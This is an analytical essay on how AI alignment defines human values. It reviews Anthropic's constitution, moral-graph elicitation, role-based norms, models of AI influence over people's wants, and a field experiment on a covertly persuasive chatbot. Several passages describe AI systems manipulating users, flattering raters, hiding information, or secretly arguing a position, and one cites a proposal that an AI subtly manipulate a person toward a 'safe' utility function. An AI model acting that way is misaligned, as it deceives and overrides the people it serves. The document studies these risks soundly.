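Researchers often adopt a standard without stating it. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers about value alignment and finds that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. The team added "does it define value?" to its list of questions about each paper only after noticing how few did. The 94 papers were published between 2016 and 2024 and cite four influential works by researchers at AI companies, so they may not represent the rest of the field.

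Anthropic is more explicit in the constitution for its Claude models, which it published in January 2026 and also uses in training. Anthropic asks Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of what its principals want. These principals are Anthropic itself, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the people who use it. Claude should take requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and consider the person's underlying goal and unstated standards. For example, someone who asks for help with one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention other bugs it notices. Claude should also respect people's right to make their own decisions and care about users' long-term well-being.

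Claude still has to attribute values to people under this guidance, because looking for the goal behind a request means attributing a goal to the person who made it. The guidance narrows the range of acceptable attributions, since nobody following it would conclude that Ruth secretly hates saving, but it leaves some cases open. When Ruth asks at ten in the evening to buy a coat, Claude has to balance her immediate wish and her right to decide, which favor the purchase, against her reasons for saving and her long-term well-being, which may count against it.

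The constitution goes further in one place, where it treats reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. If Ruth endorses saving on reflection, extending this test to her spending would support reading A, on which she wants to save and fails when tired. Anthropic would then have decided which of Ruth's judgments has authority, even though the judgment itself would be hers.

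The people a system affects could also set the standard. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans. They define values as criteria that people use when choosing and care about for more than practical reasons. When you choose a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend, you need one that is open, but you may care more that it is a good place for an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion is a value in their sense.

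A chatbot interviewed the participants about how an AI should answer three divisive questions, including one from a Christian girl who was considering an abortion. It helped each participant formulate a value, such as encouraging the girl to make her own choice without imposing any other agenda. Participants then compared pairs of values and said which was wiser in that situation. The researchers combined these judgments into a "moral graph," whose arrows lead from each value to values judged wiser. About 89 percent of the participants felt the process represented them well, and 89 percent thought the graph was fair even if others hadn't voted their own value the wisest.

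This gives the standard more legitimacy than a company could give it alone. But it still involves interpretation, because a language model interviewed people and put their values into words. Participants also said they came away with a clearer idea of what mattered to them. The model may have helped them discover their values, or helped create them. We can't tell which from their approval, since people in the choice blindness experiments sincerely defended choices they hadn't made.

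### Aligning an assistant with its role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person's preferences make a poor target for a general-purpose assistant, because people construct their preferences in context, change them over time, and sometimes can't compare their options. It proposes instead to align an AI with the norms that suit its social role, which the people concerned should negotiate and agree on. A general-purpose assistant would aim to be a good assistant, in roughly the sense that someone can be a good nurse or accountant.

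They argue that developers already do something like this. When raters compare a language model's answers, they usually judge how helpful, harmless or truthful an answer is rather than how much they would enjoy receiving it. On this view, the ratings are evidence about a shared standard for answers, and it is a mistake to describe the task as finding a "true reward function" in somebody's head. This account fits raters who follow written guidelines better than users who click on the answer they like.

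Tan and colleagues suggest that a good assistant would not assume that it knew someone's preferences, or that her preferences about one matter carried over to another. When a choice was hard, it would help her make an informed decision without pretending to know which option was best. It would respect her values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and let them change without manipulating her. It would also refuse to help her harm others.

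This advice works well for Joan. A good assistant would tell her when the hospital needs an answer, find out what the job would mean for her pension, remind her of what she has said for and against living in Lisbon, and leave the decision to her. Her friends could agree that this was good assistance while disagreeing about whether she really wants to live there, so an assistant in this role doesn't need to settle that question.

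Ruth's case is harder. If her assistant lets a value take priority over an immediate request, it has to know whether saving is one of her values or only something she talks about in the mornings. If it always defers to her latest request, it in practice treats reading B as correct. Tan and colleagues accept that an assistant would still have to learn each user's preferences, but they say this is separate from learning how to assist someone who has them. The two tasks are separate, but the norms of the role determine which preferences the assistant needs to learn and how confident it must be before it acts on them. Role-based norms therefore narrow the range of values the assistant has to attribute to a user, but it still has to attribute some.

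Role-based norms also don't fit Christiano's definition exactly. If Joan asked her assistant to forge a reference, an assistant that aims to be good at its job may refuse, even though she definitely wants the forgery. It would then be aligned with its role but, by Christiano's definition, not with Joan on that request. People who prefer role-based norms might see this as an advantage.

### When a change counts as manipulation

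Armstrong suggests that if we were confident that the utility function his agenda produces was fairly safe, we might want the AI to subtly manipulate the person toward it. When a commenter asked why, Armstrong answered that the person's preferences are inconsistent, and that if a machine told her what her true preferences were, she would probably insist that they were slightly different. Another commenter thought it better to let her rebel, since she would trust the AI much less if she discovered the manipulation.

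If an AI can change what people want, it can produce a match without learning anything about them. Companies may already do this on a small scale. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and infers from their purchases that they like the product.

To model this, they add a switch to each situation. While the switch is off, the person acts as usual, and they assume that she acts perfectly rationally on her original reward function R. The AI can turn the switch on and choose a new reward function N. She then does whatever would be best by N. The change might come about through propaganda, drugs or brain surgery. Three readings fit everything she does:

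| Her wants | Her planner | What the AI did |
|---|---|---|
| R before the change, N after it | Rational throughout | Gave her new wants, which she now pursues |
| R throughout | Rational before, controlled by the AI after | Made her act against what she wants |
| R before the change, N after it | Rational before, controlled by the AI after | Took control of her, and by coincidence made her do what she now wants |

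An AI can't tell from a person's behavior whether it has given her new wants or overridden her old ones. Armstrong and Mindermann propose using regret to distinguish the two. Under a given reading of her reward function, the AI *overrides* that function when it puts her in a situation where her behavior leads to high regret by it. Suppose she does what is best by a reward function R before the AI intervenes, and what is best by another, N, afterwards. If we read her as wanting R throughout, the AI has overridden her unless the best conduct by N also happens to be good by R. If we read her as wanting N after the change, her later behavior leads to no regret.

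Whether an assistant overrides Ruth depends on which of her two main readings we choose. As in the earlier comparison of assistants, saving on both a rested and a tired evening has a regret of 0 on reading A and 1 on reading B, while leaving her habits alone has a regret of 1 on A and 0 on B. If we count a regret of 1 as high, making her save overrides her on reading B and helps her on reading A. More strangely, leaving her alone overrides her on reading A. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their definition has no natural default, so an AI that could make someone perfectly rational and doesn't is overriding her too. They admit that the definition doesn't capture mental integrity or self-determination. Most people would say that an assistant that took control of Ruth's hands had wronged her, even if she really did want to save.

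Uncertainty about what a person wants can make things worse. Suppose an AI is 99 percent sure that someone wants R throughout, and gives a 1 percent probability to the reading on which she would want whatever new goal it gave her. Her life is difficult, and over ten days she can earn at most 1 point by R. But the AI could give her a goal that is very easy to satisfy and would earn 10 points by N, while her new conduct would still earn 0.95 by R. If it changes her, the expected score is

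0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 0.95 = 1.04

This is more than the 1 point she can get if the AI leaves her alone, so an AI that maximizes the expected score will change her. If her new conduct earned only 0.8 by R, the expected score would be about 0.89, and the AI would not change her. The calculation also assumes that points by R and points by N are comparable, which a person who feared the change might deny. Armstrong and Mindermann add that when a person is *not* fully rational, an AI that is certain what she wants can always gain by taking control and pursuing it better than she does.

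### Which self should judge

The override model measures regret by one reward function at a time. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask what an AI should maximize when a person's reward function changes over time and the AI can influence those changes. A person's beliefs, moods and preferences at a given time make up her *cognitive state*, and each cognitive state has its own reward function for scoring events.

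In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them and scores the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. His running total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. They show that an AI that plans more than two steps ahead and maximizes the sum of Bob's scores at each moment will always convert him, which he would have hated before the change but approves of afterwards.

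We can't tell from the numbers whether converting Bob is wrong. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem desirable. Suppose the numbers described a child who hates her first violin lesson and loves all the later ones. We might think her teacher did her a favor. As with Ruth's readings, we need a normative assumption to distinguish the cases.

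They compare eight possible aims for an AI and find a problem with each:

| What the AI maximizes | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction at each moment, by the person's wants at that moment | It can pay to make her easier to satisfy |
| Satisfaction with the whole course of events, by her final wants | Any influence is allowed if she ends up approving |
| Satisfaction by her initial wants | It can lock those wants in, or make her miserable later |
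| Satisfaction by the wants she would have had without the AI | It can't help her improve on those wants, and may still influence her badly |
| Satisfaction at each moment, without affecting how her wants develop | It may permit almost nothing |
| Satisfaction in the next moment only | It still rewards quick tricks, and makes the AI less capable |
| Satisfaction by one specially chosen set of wants | Somebody has to choose it |
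| Improvements on doing nothing that no possible version of her would regret | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

One surprising weakness is that an AI that optimizes only for someone's initial wants can still have an incentive to change her. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that maximizes the satisfaction of his initial wants will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he then scores every further day at −10.

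They also think familiar methods resemble some of these aims. Recommender systems that maximize clicks over time resemble the first, because each click reflects what the user wants when she clicks. Training language models on ratings resembles the second, because raters judge an answer after reading it. A model can do well by flattering a rater or hiding information from her. Making systems plan less far ahead prevents some kinds of slow influence, but encourages clickbait, which gets a click now and loses the user's trust later.

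Carroll and colleagues propose the last aim in the table themselves. An option qualifies only if it is at least as good as inaction by *every* reward function the person could come to have. This is the rule we used to compare assistants on readings A and B, with possible selves in place of readings, and it has the same limitation. Bob's two selves disagree about every conspiracy theory, so the AI can only leave him alone. They say that if no option qualifies, developers should perhaps ask whether to build the system at all.

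Their analysis assumes that we know what a person wants at each moment. They think this strengthens their conclusion, since the problem remains even with complete knowledge. The problem is harder for an interpretivist who thinks that different readings of a person are sometimes equally good, because an AI might have to choose both which of Bob's selves to serve and which reading of that self to adopt.

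Bob could have told the AI beforehand that he never wanted to become a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't express such a meta-preference directly, because a reward function can't score a transition to a different reward function. They suggest adding a way to do so, which would help as long as Bob's view of the change stayed the same. But the conspiracy theories might change his meta-preferences too, so that he was glad he had come to believe them. The AI would then have to decide whether the earlier or the later Bob had authority over the change.

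Changes to a person are easier to accept when they come from learning or reflection, which Tan and colleagues distinguish from changes that leave her no better informed. If Joan loses interest in Lisbon because she learns what nurses earn there, we can say that she always wanted a decent income and now knows more. If she loses interest because her assistant brought up her mother's health whenever she mentioned Portugal, we can't explain the change that way, even if everything the assistant told her was true.

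### Covert and open persuasion

Most studies of how easily chatbots can change people have paid participants to discuss a topic with a chatbot that is trying to persuade them. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models this way on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. An AI that wanted to change its principal unnoticed would have to use a different method.

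Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran a field experiment on this, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups. The first used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks. The second used a version secretly instructed to argue against each person's existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The third used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

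These were the average shifts toward the side the chatbot argued for:

| Measure | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Overall attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Overall attitude, on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Support for paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect on overall attitude was barely distinguishable from zero, and the effect of 1 percentage point was not statistically significant. The open conversation affected attitudes about ten times as much.

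One reason is that the covert chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people in its group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had chosen a topic related to jobs and money. After five weeks, only a third of the group had been exposed, so the researchers added news stories and suggested questions about the economy. But rarity isn't the whole explanation. Velez and colleagues estimated that the effect on people who received a covert argument was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People who encountered more covert arguments were no more persuaded. The arguments were also short. A typical covert conversation had 54 words in sentences that mentioned basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

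People in the covert group were also slightly more likely to say the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

The effects could be larger or smaller in other settings. Many Americans have no firm opinion on basic income, so it may have been easier to change their minds about it than about abortion. On the other hand, the researchers kept the covert instruction mild and didn't train the models specially for persuasion, and participants knew they were in a study. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, so we don't know how long it lasted. In a related test, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favorably. This moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and the effect was still 0.101 three weeks later, so at least some such changes last for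 weeks.

People's answers can change without a change in what they basically want. Someone who hears that basic income would help her sister may support it because she already cared about her sister, in which case she has a new belief but the same goals. Or she may have given in to a fluent opponent. The experiment doesn't distinguish these possibilities, and the three readings in Armstrong and Mindermann's model suggest that measuring opinions more precisely wouldn't be enough to do so.

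The results also show that secrecy and the size of a change are different concerns. Under Anthropic's constitution, if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. The covert chatbot clearly fails this test, but an open conversation could pass it even though it changed people far more. Disclosure lets a person object or leave, but it doesn't ensure that she will still want what she wanted before.

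Ruth has less protection than the people in the experiment. Everyday money and work came up in only 4.5 percent of their conversations, whereas she discusses money with her assistant every evening. The assistant would not need to wait for the subject to come up or hide its purpose. She might even ask it, one morning, to argue with her whenever she wants to buy something late at night. Suppose that after a few months she saves money even on evenings when she is tired, and says she is glad. On reading A, the assistant has helped her overcome a weakness, but on reading B, it has talked her out of something she wanted.
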